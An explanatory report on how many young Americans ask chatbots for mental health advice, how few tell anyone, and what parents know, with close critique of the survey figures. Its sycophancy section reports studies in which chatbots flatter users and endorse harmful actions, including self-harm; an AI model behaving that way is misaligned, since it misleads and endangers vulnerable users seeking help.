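# Why most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell no one, and what clinicians advise parents to do

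## Chatbots as a source of mental health advice for the young

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the best-known chatbots have run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Teenagers in the United States use chatbots mainly to look things up, do homework and have fun. Some also ask them for advice about sadness, anger or worry, often without any adult knowing. This use now concerns psychiatrists, pediatricians and parents.

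### Kinds of chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, answers questions on any subject. Its makers did not build it as therapy, but a user can ask it for homework help and, in the next message, for mental health advice, as the physician Ateev Mehrotra points out in Brown University School of Public Health's *The AI therapist will see you now* (2025). Mehrotra worked on *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, the first nationally representative American survey of the practice, which the research organization RAND helped to run in early 2025. His impression is that young people mostly take such questions to general-purpose chatbots, though the data are poor. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention nonprofit, and its partner Surgo Health found some support for this when they surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Twelve percent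 had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had used tools built for some other purpose.

Companies design companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or character. Michael Robb, who researches teenagers' use of them, cites Character.AI, where users talk with fictional people, celebrities or anime figures, and Replika, whose maker markets it as a personal "friend" or "partner" that remembers earlier conversations. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teenagers' suicides. Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that published *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, recommends that no one under 18 use companion chatbots.

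A few developers have built programs specifically for young people's mental health, but there is little evidence that these programs work. The review *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* describes REALbot, a chatbot for rural LGBTQ+ teenagers that 20 people tried for a week. They liked it and wrote to it often, but the researchers detected no significant change in isolation or depressive symptoms. The trial was probably too small and short to detect one.

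General-purpose chatbots have some safeguards. Mehrotra and colleagues asked several of them suicide-related questions hundreds of times. The chatbots almost always declined to respond to the most dangerous questions or recommended a crisis line, but their responses to less dangerous questions varied widely. The team did not test the chatbots hundreds of messages into a conversation, when Mehrotra suspects safeguards may weaken.

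### Sycophancy

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training, in which companies ask users which of two answers they prefer and train the model on their choices. Mehrotra remarks that if one answer calls the user brilliant, the user will probably pick it. Therapists sometimes have to tell clients that a thought is mistaken, and training on users' preferences does little to teach a model to do that.

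In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 AI models explicitly endorsed what a user had done. The models did so about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases. The researchers also tested the models on statements describing potentially harmful actions, including self-harm. Of the responses that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the action.

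Those models date from 2025. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which compares models by rating the flattery and agreement in their responses, reports no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time. This is only mildly reassuring, because sycophancy could still be high even if it isn't increasing.

People like chatbots that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic version became more convinced they had been right and less willing to make amends, and rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% wanted to keep talking with the sycophantic one,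 typically because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who talked with a sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than those who talked with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

Neither team studied teenagers as a group, so applying these results to a 14-year-old takes some inference. The results do undermine the common practice of measuring a chatbot's advice by how helpful users say it is, because users may be rating how it felt to receive the advice.

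### How many teenagers use them

The survey usually cited is *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Sixty-four percent used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. More than half had used one to search for information (57%) or get help with schoolwork (54%). Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

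That 12% is an average, and the rate varied considerably by race and ethnicity. Among Black teenagers, 21% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had already used a chatbot. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

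### The shortage of care

Many young people who need treatment do not get it. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use, estimates that 3.7 million Americans aged 12 to 17, or 15.1% of the age group, had a major depressive episode in 2025. Of these, 57.7% received some mental health treatment that year, and about 1.6 million received none. Many still go untreated even though the share with a major depressive episode has fallen from 21% in 2021, as The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* notes.

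Mehrotra argues that comparing a chatbot with a therapist is a mistake because, for many people, the alternative to a chatbot is nothing. Therapy costs money, appointments are scarce, and therapists are unavailable at one in the morning. The argument is persuasive, but Mehrotra's further claim that the "vast majority" of Americans who need care cannot get it goes beyond the federal figures for depressed adolescents, which show that most get at least some care.

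Teenagers also cite at least four other reasons more often than cost for going without treatment. The Jed Foundation reports that among adolescents with depression who wanted treatment and did not get it, 87% thought they should be able to handle the problem on their own, 63% worried about what people would think or say, 57% feared that their information would not stay private, and 54% did not think treatment would help. A chatbot suits the first three concerns rather well, since a teenager can consult it without an appointment and without anyone they know finding out. But the company receives every word, and 71% of the children in the March 2026 Common Sense Media survey knew that chatbots might use what they type for training.

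The typical user, however, also has other help. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found 662 students in English schools who had used AI for mental health support in the past year. All but 52 of them (92.1%) had also had support from somewhere else, and 46.1% had had support from formal services. Yet 63.2% of those who answered the question wanted more support than they had. In the American survey by the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, 65% of young people who used AI for their mental health said they had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. These results are compatible, because a student may see a school counselor and still not trust the counselor with everything.

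### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the share of AI users who use it for mental health range from 3% to 70%, according to a review cited in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. Estimates vary widely even among surveys of young people.

| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | Students in England, mostly 11 to 18, early 2025 | AI for mental health support, past year | 2.7% |
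| McClain and colleagues | Americans aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot, ever | 12% |
| *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* | Americans aged 12 to 21, early 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous, ever | 13.1% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | American AI users aged 9 to 17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI, ever | 37% |
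| NPR, on a Jed Foundation survey | 5,500 American students | Schoolwork, and also companionship or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |
| Common Sense Media, companion survey | American teenagers | Any use of an "AI companion," ever | 72% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different groups. The 37% figure counts only children who use AI, and the share of all children in that survey is about 32%. The Jed Foundation's students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in its programs, so the sample is not nationally representative.

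The wording of the survey questions accounts for more of the difference. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He had sought help when nervous and had arguably discussed his feelings, but it is much less certain that he would tick a box marked "mental health support." The 72% figure is an even looser measure, because Robb's definition of an AI companion includes role-play with characters from a favorite show. Only about one in three teenagers in that survey had used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that included emotional support among several other uses.

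The way researchers ask about AI can also affect the figures they get. Okechukwu and colleagues note that many researchers ask how people use AI and list mental health among the uses. They instead asked students where they had found mental health support and listed AI among sources ranging from websites to specialist services, which they think may have lowered their figure. The English and first RAND surveys took place within months of each other, but one figure was nearly five times the other. Differences in country and age will explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

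Estimates of how often people discuss mental health with chatbots depend heavily on the definition used. For *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, published in August 2026, McBain, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They had a language model score each conversation from 0 to 2 on how central mental health was, how far the user was seeking help, how much clinical vocabulary it contained and how severe the distress was. Their conservative definition required an identifiable real person who explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. Their expansive definition required only that mental health come up, even in passing. A request for help with a school essay on depression would meet only this definition. It covered 30,394 conversations (4.90%),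 about 23 times as many as the conservative one.

Neither percentage is a rate for teenagers. The abstract presents the work as a study of adolescents, but the methods describe no selection by age. The expansive estimate of 4.90% is also rough. When human reviewers checked 370 conversations, they found that the model had flagged 87% of those about mental health, but a third of the conversations it flagged were about something else. It wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated conversations, a share as large as the estimate itself.

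These percentages don't contradict the surveys, because they measure shares of conversations and the surveys count people. If a student has 200 conversations in a year and one is about panic attacks, a survey counts that student as someone who uses chatbots for mental health advice, but the conversation is only 0.5% of the student's transcripts. McBain and colleagues want future studies to report crisis conversations, clinical help-seeking and broader emotional talk separately, since each calls for different safeguards.

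*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, June 2026) reports a national survey in which an estimated 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought advice or help from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those users, 63.3% had told no one.

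## What the survey asked and what it found

Both of those figures come from an online questionnaire that 1,009 young people completed in November 2025. The findings about whether users told anyone rest on the roughly 190 respondents who had used a chatbot for mental health advice. That is enough people to establish that most users had told no one, but too few for much finer detail. Some of the claims that reporters and the researchers have made from the survey, especially about rapid growth, look weaker after some simple calculations.

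### The sample

The respondents belong to RAND's American Youth Panel, a standing group of people aged 12 to 21 who regularly take surveys. RAND launched the panel in 2024 with funding from the Gates Foundation and now offers researchers access to about 2,000 members, according to RAND's *Preparing Students for What Comes Next* (2026). For the chatbot survey, the researchers invited 1,727 people and 58.4% completed it, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). (AJMC, a managed-care journal, names the panel as the American Life Panel, which is RAND's older panel of adults.)

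That completion rate covers only people who had already joined the panel, and most people RAND approached never joined. *Students Lose Interest in Math* (Schwartz, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND recruited the first members. RAND mailed letters, each with a two-dollar bill showing through the envelope, to 65,000 homes where public and commercial records suggested a young person lived. An adult signed up in about one home in 13. Those aged 18 to 21 joined the youth panel directly, but younger people could join only through a parent. RAND invited 1,026 children whose parents had agreed, and 631 joined. It has recruited more members since.

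Parents could give blanket permission or approve each survey separately. If they chose separate approval, RAND emailed them a description of the survey before contacting the child. Because the survey asked about something young people often don't tell their parents, a 14-year-old whose mother had just read the description might be less willing to admit to asking a chatbot for mental health advice. An uneasy parent could also withhold approval. Either would make use among minors look rarer than it is, though by how much is unknown.

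The researchers counted answers from under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample would match the 42.8 million Americans in this age range. This weighting can correct for having too few boys or too few Hispanic respondents, but not for differences that nobody measured, such as how comfortable people are talking about their feelings.

### Use, frequency and helpfulness

The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI as examples of chatbots. Respondents who had ever asked one for mental health advice said how often they did so, how helpful the advice was and whether they had told anyone. All respondents also said whether they had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months.

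The survey defined users very broadly. Its examples included both general-purpose and companion chatbots, and the researchers did not ask which ones people had used. They also did not separate chatbots built for therapy from the rest, according to *One In Five Young People Using AI For Mental Health Advice*, an NBC News report carried by My Houston Majic. Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) adds that they did not ask about diagnoses or assess the quality of the advice. A 13-year-old who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam and a 20-year-old with severe depression who talks to a Character.AI persona every night both count as users.

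The 19.2% who met this definition represent about 8.2 million people. The paper's wording, quoted in KPRC Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026), is that they had "ever used" a chatbot this way as of 2025, so a single conversation two years earlier was enough. Some reports instead describe them as having used chatbots this way "in 2025."

Most users (57.2%) asked chatbots for mental health advice less than once a month. KPRC reports that 5.8% did so daily or almost daily, another 10.8% at least weekly and another 26.3% at least monthly. Allowing for rounding, these add up to the 42.8% in the abstract who asked at least monthly.

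Of the users, 91.7% found the advice helpful, but only about 25% called it very helpful. Another 66.7% called it somewhat helpful, and 8.3% said it was not helpful. The researchers warn that the positive ratings may reflect the chatbots' sycophancy more than the quality of their advice.

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the press release for the study, compares the 19.2% of young people who used chatbots for mental health advice with the 19.8% who reported receiving counseling from a mental health professional. Several news outlets repeated the comparison, but the researchers caution in the paper that the two measures are not directly comparable. Counseling usually means a series of appointments, whereas a single message to ChatGPT counts as chatbot use. It would be fairer to compare counseling with regular chatbot use, and only about one respondent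 in 12 consulted a chatbot at least monthly.

### Who used chatbots this way

McBain and colleagues report the main differences between groups as adjusted odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of a group use chatbots for mental health advice, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios are adjusted using a statistical model that holds the other measured characteristics constant. The comparison between the sexes, for instance, accounts for any difference in their ages.

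| Comparison | Adjusted odds ratio for use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Females compared with males | 2.10 | 1.36 to 3.23 |
| Ages 18 to 21 compared with 12 to 14 | 3.65 | 1.98 to 6.74 |
| Had spoken with a physician about mental health, compared with had not | 1.89 | 1.18 to 3.03 |

None of the intervals includes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the three differences. Their sizes are much less certain. The odds for the oldest group could plausibly be anywhere from twice to more than six times those of the youngest.

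An odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of likelihoods when the outcome is as common as this one. AJMC reports that respondents aged 18 to 21 were "nearly 4 times as likely" to be users as those aged 12 to 14, but the figure behind that claim, 3.65, is an odds ratio. If 10% of the youngest group were users, for example, their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 3.65 gives odds of 0.406 for the oldest group, so 29% of them would be users, making them 2.9 times as likely to be users as the youngest group. The odds ratio for sex, 2.10, also exaggerates the difference. Since half the population is male and 19.2% of everyone were users, it implies that roughly 14% of males and 25% of females were users, so females were about 1.8 times as likely to be users.

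Chatbot use was more common among young people who had seen a physician, though this doesn't mean that most users had seen one. One might expect the opposite if chatbots mainly served young people with no access to care. The obvious explanation is that people in distress seek help in several places at once, but the researchers could not adjust for distress because it was not among the characteristics in their model.

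The evidence on race is weaker. Among users, Black respondents had 5.45 times the odds of White respondents of seeking advice at least monthly, but the confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66. The researchers say the sample for this comparison was small and the finding needs further study. The team's earlier survey, from the start of 2025, found that Black users were much less likely than White users to call the advice helpful (adjusted odds ratio 0.15). The two surveys can't yet establish that Black users rely on chatbots more but like the advice less, since the earlier one had only 103 Black respondents, perhaps a dozen or so of them users.

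Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School, a co-author, says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (2026) that he was surprised to find no significant difference between rural and metropolitan areas. He suggests that if the finding holds up, chatbots might ease the effects of the rural shortage of clinicians. However, the sample included so few users that the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

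### How much use grew

The press release led with the finding that use had risen "by more than 40%" in a year, from 13.1% in the earlier survey to 19.2%. A month later, RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a commentary by one of the researchers, described the rise as from about 1 in 8 young people to about 1 in 5 "in a single year."

The increase from 13.1% to 19.2% is 6.1 percentage points, or 47% in relative terms, but some outlets report it differently. AJMC calls it a 6.1% increase, and the Harvard Gazette says 60 percent, which follows from the rounded fractions (an eighth to a fifth) but not from the survey results. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) confirms that the researchers conducted the earlier survey in February and March 2025, not in 2024 as several outlets report. The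 interval was therefore eight or nine months, so the increase, if real, was faster than the press release suggests.

But the surveys differ in more than their dates, as the table shows. Its last two rows are calculations from the published percentages.

| | February and March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of respondents | RAND's American Life Panel and Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | RAND's American Youth Panel |
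| Respondents | 1,058 | 1,009 |
| Technology in the question | Generative AI | AI chatbots |
| Examples given | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI, Meta AI, Character.AI |
| Feelings in the question | Sad, angry or nervous | Sad, angry, nervous or stressed |
| Had ever sought advice or help | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Users who did so at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Monthly users as a share of all young people | 8.6% | 8.2% |
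| Less frequent users as a share of all young people | 4.5% | 11.0% |

The share of young people who sought advice from chatbots at least monthly did not rise. In early 2025, 13.1% of the age group sought advice and 65.5% of those did so at least monthly, which is 8.6% of the age group. In November, 19.2% sought advice and 42.8% of those did so at least monthly, or 8.2%. Each share is about 3.5 million people. The increase in overall use came entirely from people who sought advice less than once a month, whose share more than doubled.

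One explanation is that many young people tried a chatbot for the first time during 2025 but did not make a habit of it. A question about whether someone has "ever" done something includes people who tried it only once. Another explanation is that the November question was easier to say yes to. Stress is milder and more common than sadness or anger, so a student who had asked ChatGPT for help with exam stress could reasonably have answered no in March and yes in November. The additional examples may also have reminded some respondents of conversations with Character.AI or Meta AI that they would not have thought of as "generative AI." Both changes would add mostly occasional users, which is the pattern in the data. The new panel could also have shifted the results in either direction.

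The 13.1% is also an uncertain baseline. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* had only 147 respondents aged 18 to 21, whom the researchers weighted to represent 37.0% of the population. In this group, 22.2% were users, so about 33 people contributed 8.2 of the 13.1 percentage points, well over half of the estimate. Ten more yes answers from this group would have raised the overall figure to roughly 15.6%, and the increase by November would have looked much smaller.

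Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the 6-percentage-point rise in the share who have ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, allowing roughly for the weighting. Reported monthly use fell by 0.4 points, with a margin of about 3 points, so actual monthly use may have risen or fallen somewhat. But the data fit poorly with monthly use also having grown by 40%, which would have brought it to about 12%.

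It is therefore fair to say that more young people have tried asking chatbots for mental health advice, but not that they are coming to rely on it much more. According to the commentary, the growth "should end any illusion that this is a speculative problem," but 3.5 million monthly users would have justified that conclusion in March. Yu expects the figure to keep rising and says the team will repeat the survey. If they keep the same panel and wording, the next result will be a much better test.

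### Whom the users had told

Of the users, 63.3% had told no one, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, "such as a parent, teacher or physician," according to KPRC. The early 2025 study reported no question about disclosure, so it is unclear whether telling no one has become more or less common.

The three percentages add up to 107.7% because some users had told both a friend and a trusted adult. If 63.3% told no one, 36.7% told someone, but the shares who told a friend and who told a trusted adult add up to 44.4%. At least 7.7% of users must therefore have told both. That leaves at most 8.7% who had told a trusted adult but not a friend, so adults were seldom the only people who knew.

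The 28.0% and 16.4% are almost certainly shares of all users, as KPRC reports, although AJMC's phrase "among those who did disclose" could suggest that they are shares of the 36.7% who told someone. If they were, more than half of that group would have told neither a friend nor a trusted adult, and it is hard to think who else they would have told.

These figures are imprecise because there were so few users. For a simple random sample of 190 people, the standard error of 63.3% is the square root of 0.633 × 0.367 ÷ 190, or about 3.5 percentage points. Doubling it gives a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 70%.

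Weighting widens the margin of error because answers that count more heavily add more chance variation. The design effect is the factor by which weighting multiplies an estimate's variance. Schwartz and colleagues report a design effect of 1.26 for the youth panel's first survey. With the same value here, the margin would be nearly 8 points, and even at the bottom of that range a majority had told no one. The 16.4% who had told a trusted adult were only about 31 people, so the true figure could easily be 11% or 22%.

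### Whether teenagers tell their parents

HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* says in its summary of the study that most adolescents "do not tell their parents" they are seeking this advice. The longer text HealthDay published under the same title says that most "aren't telling anyone." The researchers reported only the second result. The published figures group parents with teachers and physicians and give no separate number for parents.

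The claim about parents is still true of users as a whole. At least 63.3% had not told a parent, because they had told no one. If everyone who told a parent was counted in the trusted-adult category, as its description suggests, the figure is at least 83.6%. It would be higher if some of the 16.4% in that category had told only a teacher or a physician.

But many of these users were legal adults. People aged 18 to 21 used chatbots for mental health advice more than anyone else in the sample. In the early-2025 survey they made up 63% of users (8.2 of the 13.1 percentage points). For November, the odds ratio for age suggests that they were between 46% and 62% of users, if the population had the same mix of ages. The lower figure assumes that 15- to 17-year-olds behaved like the older group, and the higher one that they behaved like the younger. It is hardly alarming if a college junior doesn't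 mention ChatGPT to a parent who lives far away, and such students may be a large part of the 63.3%.

The headline is probably true for actual minors. Even if minors were only 38% of users, the bottom of the range, and every user who had told a trusted adult was a minor, 43% of the minors (16.4 ÷ 38) would have told an adult and 57% would not. So most would not have told a parent, even on these far-fetched assumptions. Sampling error could in principle close the gap, but only if almost no one aged 18 or over had told a parent, a teacher or a physician. The published odds ratios can't refine this estimate, because they describe who used chatbots, not who told no one about it.

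A bigger problem is that people can mistake silence for concealment. The researchers asked whether users had told anyone, and someone can answer "no" without having hidden anything. TechTarget's *More kids use AI chatbots for mental health* describes young people as keeping their use "under wraps," which implies an effort to hide it. Some surely do hide it, for reasons this survey did not ask about. Others may never have thought it worth mentioning, much as few people announce that they looked up a headache on Google.

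Jonathan Cantor, a RAND researcher and co-author, says in the RAND release that many young people appear to be using chatbots "without the knowledge of parents, clinicians or other adults." This is a reasonable guess, but a user's silence doesn't prove that nobody knows, since a parent can see a conversation on a shared computer.

The published percentages don't show whether the users who told no one are mostly occasional users. This matters because someone who asked a chatbot once about a bad day has little to disclose, unlike someone who consults one every week. Since 42.8% of users sought advice at least monthly and 63.3% had told no one, between 6.1% and 42.8% of users fall into both groups. That is between half a million and 3.5 million young Americans.

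## What parents know and what they assume

The RAND-led team surveyed only young people, but other researchers have surveyed parents too, some about teenagers' chatbot use and others about their emotional support. Parents are often unsure whether their teenager uses chatbots. They are much more confident that their teenager is emotionally well supported, but teenagers are considerably less likely to say so.

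### Whether parents know about chatbots

Pew's autumn 2025 survey of teenagers also included their parents. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. This 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap comes more from parents being unsure than from parents wrongly believing their teenager does not use chatbots. Only 18% of parents said their teenager did not use them, half the share of teenagers who reported no use. About three in ten parents were unsure. If every parent who answered yes or no was right, the 13% of teenagers who account for the gap all had unsure parents, and roughly four in ten unsure parents had a child who used chatbots. Some parents probably said yes wrongly, and each of these mistakes means that another teenager used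 chatbots without their parent knowing. So at least 13% of teenagers, or a fifth of those who use chatbots, had a parent who did not know.

These answers are now a year old. By October 2026, NPR was reporting that nearly three-quarters of children have used chatbots by age 13, based on Common Sense Media's data. Parents may also have become more aware over that year.

Parents may know that their teenager uses a chatbot without knowing what for. ChatGPT looks much the same on a laptop whether the subject is algebra or loneliness, so a parent who glances at the screen will reasonably assume homework. Pew asked parents whether their teenager used chatbots, whether they had ever talked about it and which uses they would accept. It did not ask whether they thought their teenager had sought emotional support from one, as 12% of the teenagers had. Parents probably know less about this use than about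 chatbot use in general, but that is an inference.

Household rules don't necessarily help. In Utah, 81.7% of students say their parents have rules about screen time, content and apps, according to the Utah Department of Health and Human Services' *What parents need to know* (2025). Only half say their parents enforce the rules on screen time, and almost a third say their parents never do. Even when parents enforce a rule about which apps a child may open, they can't learn from it what the child types into a permitted one.

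### What parents would accept

Parents are comfortable with most uses of chatbots, but not with emotional support. The table compares their answers with what teenagers in the same survey said they had done.

| Use of a chatbot | Parents who would accept it | Teenagers who had done it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | About 80% | 57% |
| Fun or entertainment | About two-thirds | Almost half |
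| Help with schoolwork | About 60% | 54% |
| Casual conversation | Under a third | 16% |
| Emotional support or advice | 18% | 12% |

Emotional support was the only use that a majority of parents opposed, which gives a teenager who expects disapproval a reason to keep quiet. Still, the share of parents who would accept it was larger than the 12% of teenagers who had tried it, so it is possible, though very unlikely, that all of those teenagers had a parent who didn't mind. These percentages don't show how many of them were going against a parent's wishes.

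Just over half of parents told Pew they had talked with their teenager about using chatbots, and about four in ten said they had not. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* mistakenly reports that only four in ten do talk. Pew's question covered any conversation about using chatbots, so a warning about cheating on essays would count. Colleen McClain, who led the research, told CBS News that parents have "a lot to juggle" and that some feel judged for how they manage screen time.

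Parents in higher-income households were more likely to say that their teenager used chatbots, and 56% had talked with their teenager about them, compared with 43% in households earning under $30,000. Among parents earning $75,000 or more, 83% would accept their teenager using a chatbot to look things up, compared with about seven in ten of those earning less. But three in ten lower-income parents would accept using one for emotional support, a larger share than among middle- and upper-income parents. Lower-income parents were also the least likely to have talked with their teenager about chatbots, so disapproval can't be the only reason families don't discuss them.

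McClain and colleagues also found that Black parents were more comfortable than Hispanic or White parents with a teenager seeking emotional support from a chatbot. Black teenagers were the most likely to have done so. Parents' acceptance may make teenagers more willing to try it, or to admit it in a survey their parents signed them up for. Parents and children in the same community may also have similar views of the technology.

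### What Utah's figures measure

Figures from Utah's health department seem to show that teenagers tell their parents little about their feelings in general, which would make their silence about chatbots less surprising. According to the radio station KVNU, the department found that 93% of parents believed their children felt comfortable expressing their feelings, yet 38.8% of "severely distressed" students had not talked to anyone about their struggles.

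Deseret News (2026) attributes both percentages to the state's Student Health and Risk Prevention (SHARP) survey, but the 93% comes from a separate survey of parents.

| Result | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | Utah parents | Their child feels comfortable expressing feelings |
| 5% | Utah parents | They discussed feelings in their three most recent conversations with their teenager |
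| 38.8% | Students who had felt very sad, hopeless or suicidal | They talked to no one about it |
| 41.8% | The same students, or only those who had talked to someone | They talked to a parent |

SHARP is an anonymous questionnaire that tens of thousands of Utah students answer every two years. The parent survey, which the state ran before launching CHAT, a campaign to get families talking, was much smaller. The Utah Department of Health and Human Services' *CHAT Campaign Concepts* (2025) budgeted $17,980 to survey 400 households with children aged 14 to 17, for six to eight minutes each. If the department kept to that plan, the margin of error on the 93% is only about 2.5 points. The plan's "audience insights" already included the claim that many parents think their teenagers are "doing fine" and underestimate everyday stress. The department was looking for a gap it expected to find, which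 is a reason to look closely at the questions but doesn't make the result wrong.

Those questions don't match, because parents described how their child generally is, while students described what they had done at one of the worst times of their lives. A girl may tell her mother about quarrels and crushes but say nothing when she feels hopeless. Deseret News makes the conflict look larger by reporting that 93% of parents believe their child "would tell them" what they are feeling, a stronger claim than KVNU's.

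The two results also cover different shares of families. If, for illustration, 30% of students had been severely distressed, the 38.8% of them who told no one would be about 12% of all students. Even if the 7% of parents who lacked confidence were all parents of those students, another 5% of students would have told no one while their parents believed they were comfortable sharing feelings. The mismatch would therefore affect between 5% and 12% of families. That is enough to be a concern, but it doesn't mean that most of the 93% of parents who were confident were mistaken.

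The 41.8% figure is harder to interpret. Both news outlets report that 41.8% of the distressed students who sought help chose a parent. Since 61.2% of distressed students talked to someone, that would mean only about 26% of all distressed students talked to a parent. But the 41.8% may well be a share of all distressed students. In an earlier round of the survey, the Utah news outlet KSL reported, nearly 44% of such students had talked to friends, 40% to no one and nearly 34% to a parent. Those must be shares of the whole group, because they include the students who talked to no one. If the state calculated the 2025 figure the same way, 68% of the students who talked to anyone talked to a parent (41.8 ÷ 61.2), not the 41.8% that the outlets reported.

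This second reading has some support. In its summary for parents, the Utah Department of Health and Human Services reports that more students now talk to their parents when they feel very sad or hopeless. That is consistent with a rise from 34% to 41.8%, but not with a fall from 34% to 26%. This isn't conclusive, though, because the summary mostly compares 2025 with 2023, and KSL's figures are older.

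The 5% is less worrying than it looks, because a parent's three most recent conversations with a teenager might all have taken place the same day and been about practical matters such as lifts and dinner. It does suggest that talk about feelings is uncommon, even among parents who rated youth mental health 5.75 out of 7 as a priority.

SHARP is more useful for showing that about four in ten distressed students told no one even before ChatGPT was released, and that the share was no higher in 2025. It was 40% in the round KSL reported, 42.7% in 2023 according to the Utah State Board of Education, and 38.8% in 2025 according to *How are Utah teens really doing?* (2025), from the Utah Department of Health and Human Services. The survey runs every two years, so the round KSL reported took place in 2021 at the latest, before ChatGPT's release.

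### The national comparison

Federal researchers asked teenagers across the country how often they got the social and emotional support they needed, and asked parents nearly the same question about their child. Their paper, *Perceived Social and Emotional Support Among Teenagers* (Zablotsky, Ng and colleagues, 2024), uses interviews with 4,424 parents of children aged 12 to 17 and an online questionnaire that 1,176 of those children completed between July 2021 and December 2022.

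| How often the teenager gets the support needed | Parents | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 76.9% | 27.5% |
| Usually | 16.2% | 31.0% |
| Sometimes | 4.0% | 21.6% |
| Rarely | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| Never | 2.0% | 7.4% |

Temperament could explain much of the difference in the first row, since a teenager with loving parents may still find "always" too strong and choose "usually." Combining the top two answers narrows the gap from 49 points to 35. The bottom two answers are more worrying. One teenager in five rarely or never got the support they needed, but only about 3% of parents thought this was true of their child.

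In every group studied, parents were more likely than teenagers to say the teenagers had enough support. Among teenagers who belonged to a sexual or gender minority, 43.9% said they always or usually had enough support, and their parents were 2.11 times as likely to say so. These teenagers felt much less supported than their peers, yet about 93% of their parents thought they had enough support, the same as for parents overall. The gap was widest for Black teenagers, of whom 42.3% felt supported and whose parents were 2.27 times as likely to think they were. Black teenagers were also the group most likely to seek emotional support from chatbots in Pew's later survey. A lack of support could be one reason, but neither survey tracked whether the teenagers who felt unsupported were the same ones who turned to chatbots.

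Some of the gap may come from how the researchers collected the answers. Parents spoke to an interviewer, by phone or in person, while teenagers filled in a web form. Zablotsky and colleagues point out that people tend to give more flattering answers to an interviewer. The question also left "support" undefined, so a father may count paying for a tutor or driving to every game as support when his daughter doesn't. However, the survey could also have understated the gap. Teenagers needed a parent's permission to take part, and 45.9% completed the questionnaire, so the sample may include too few teenagers who get on badly with their parents.

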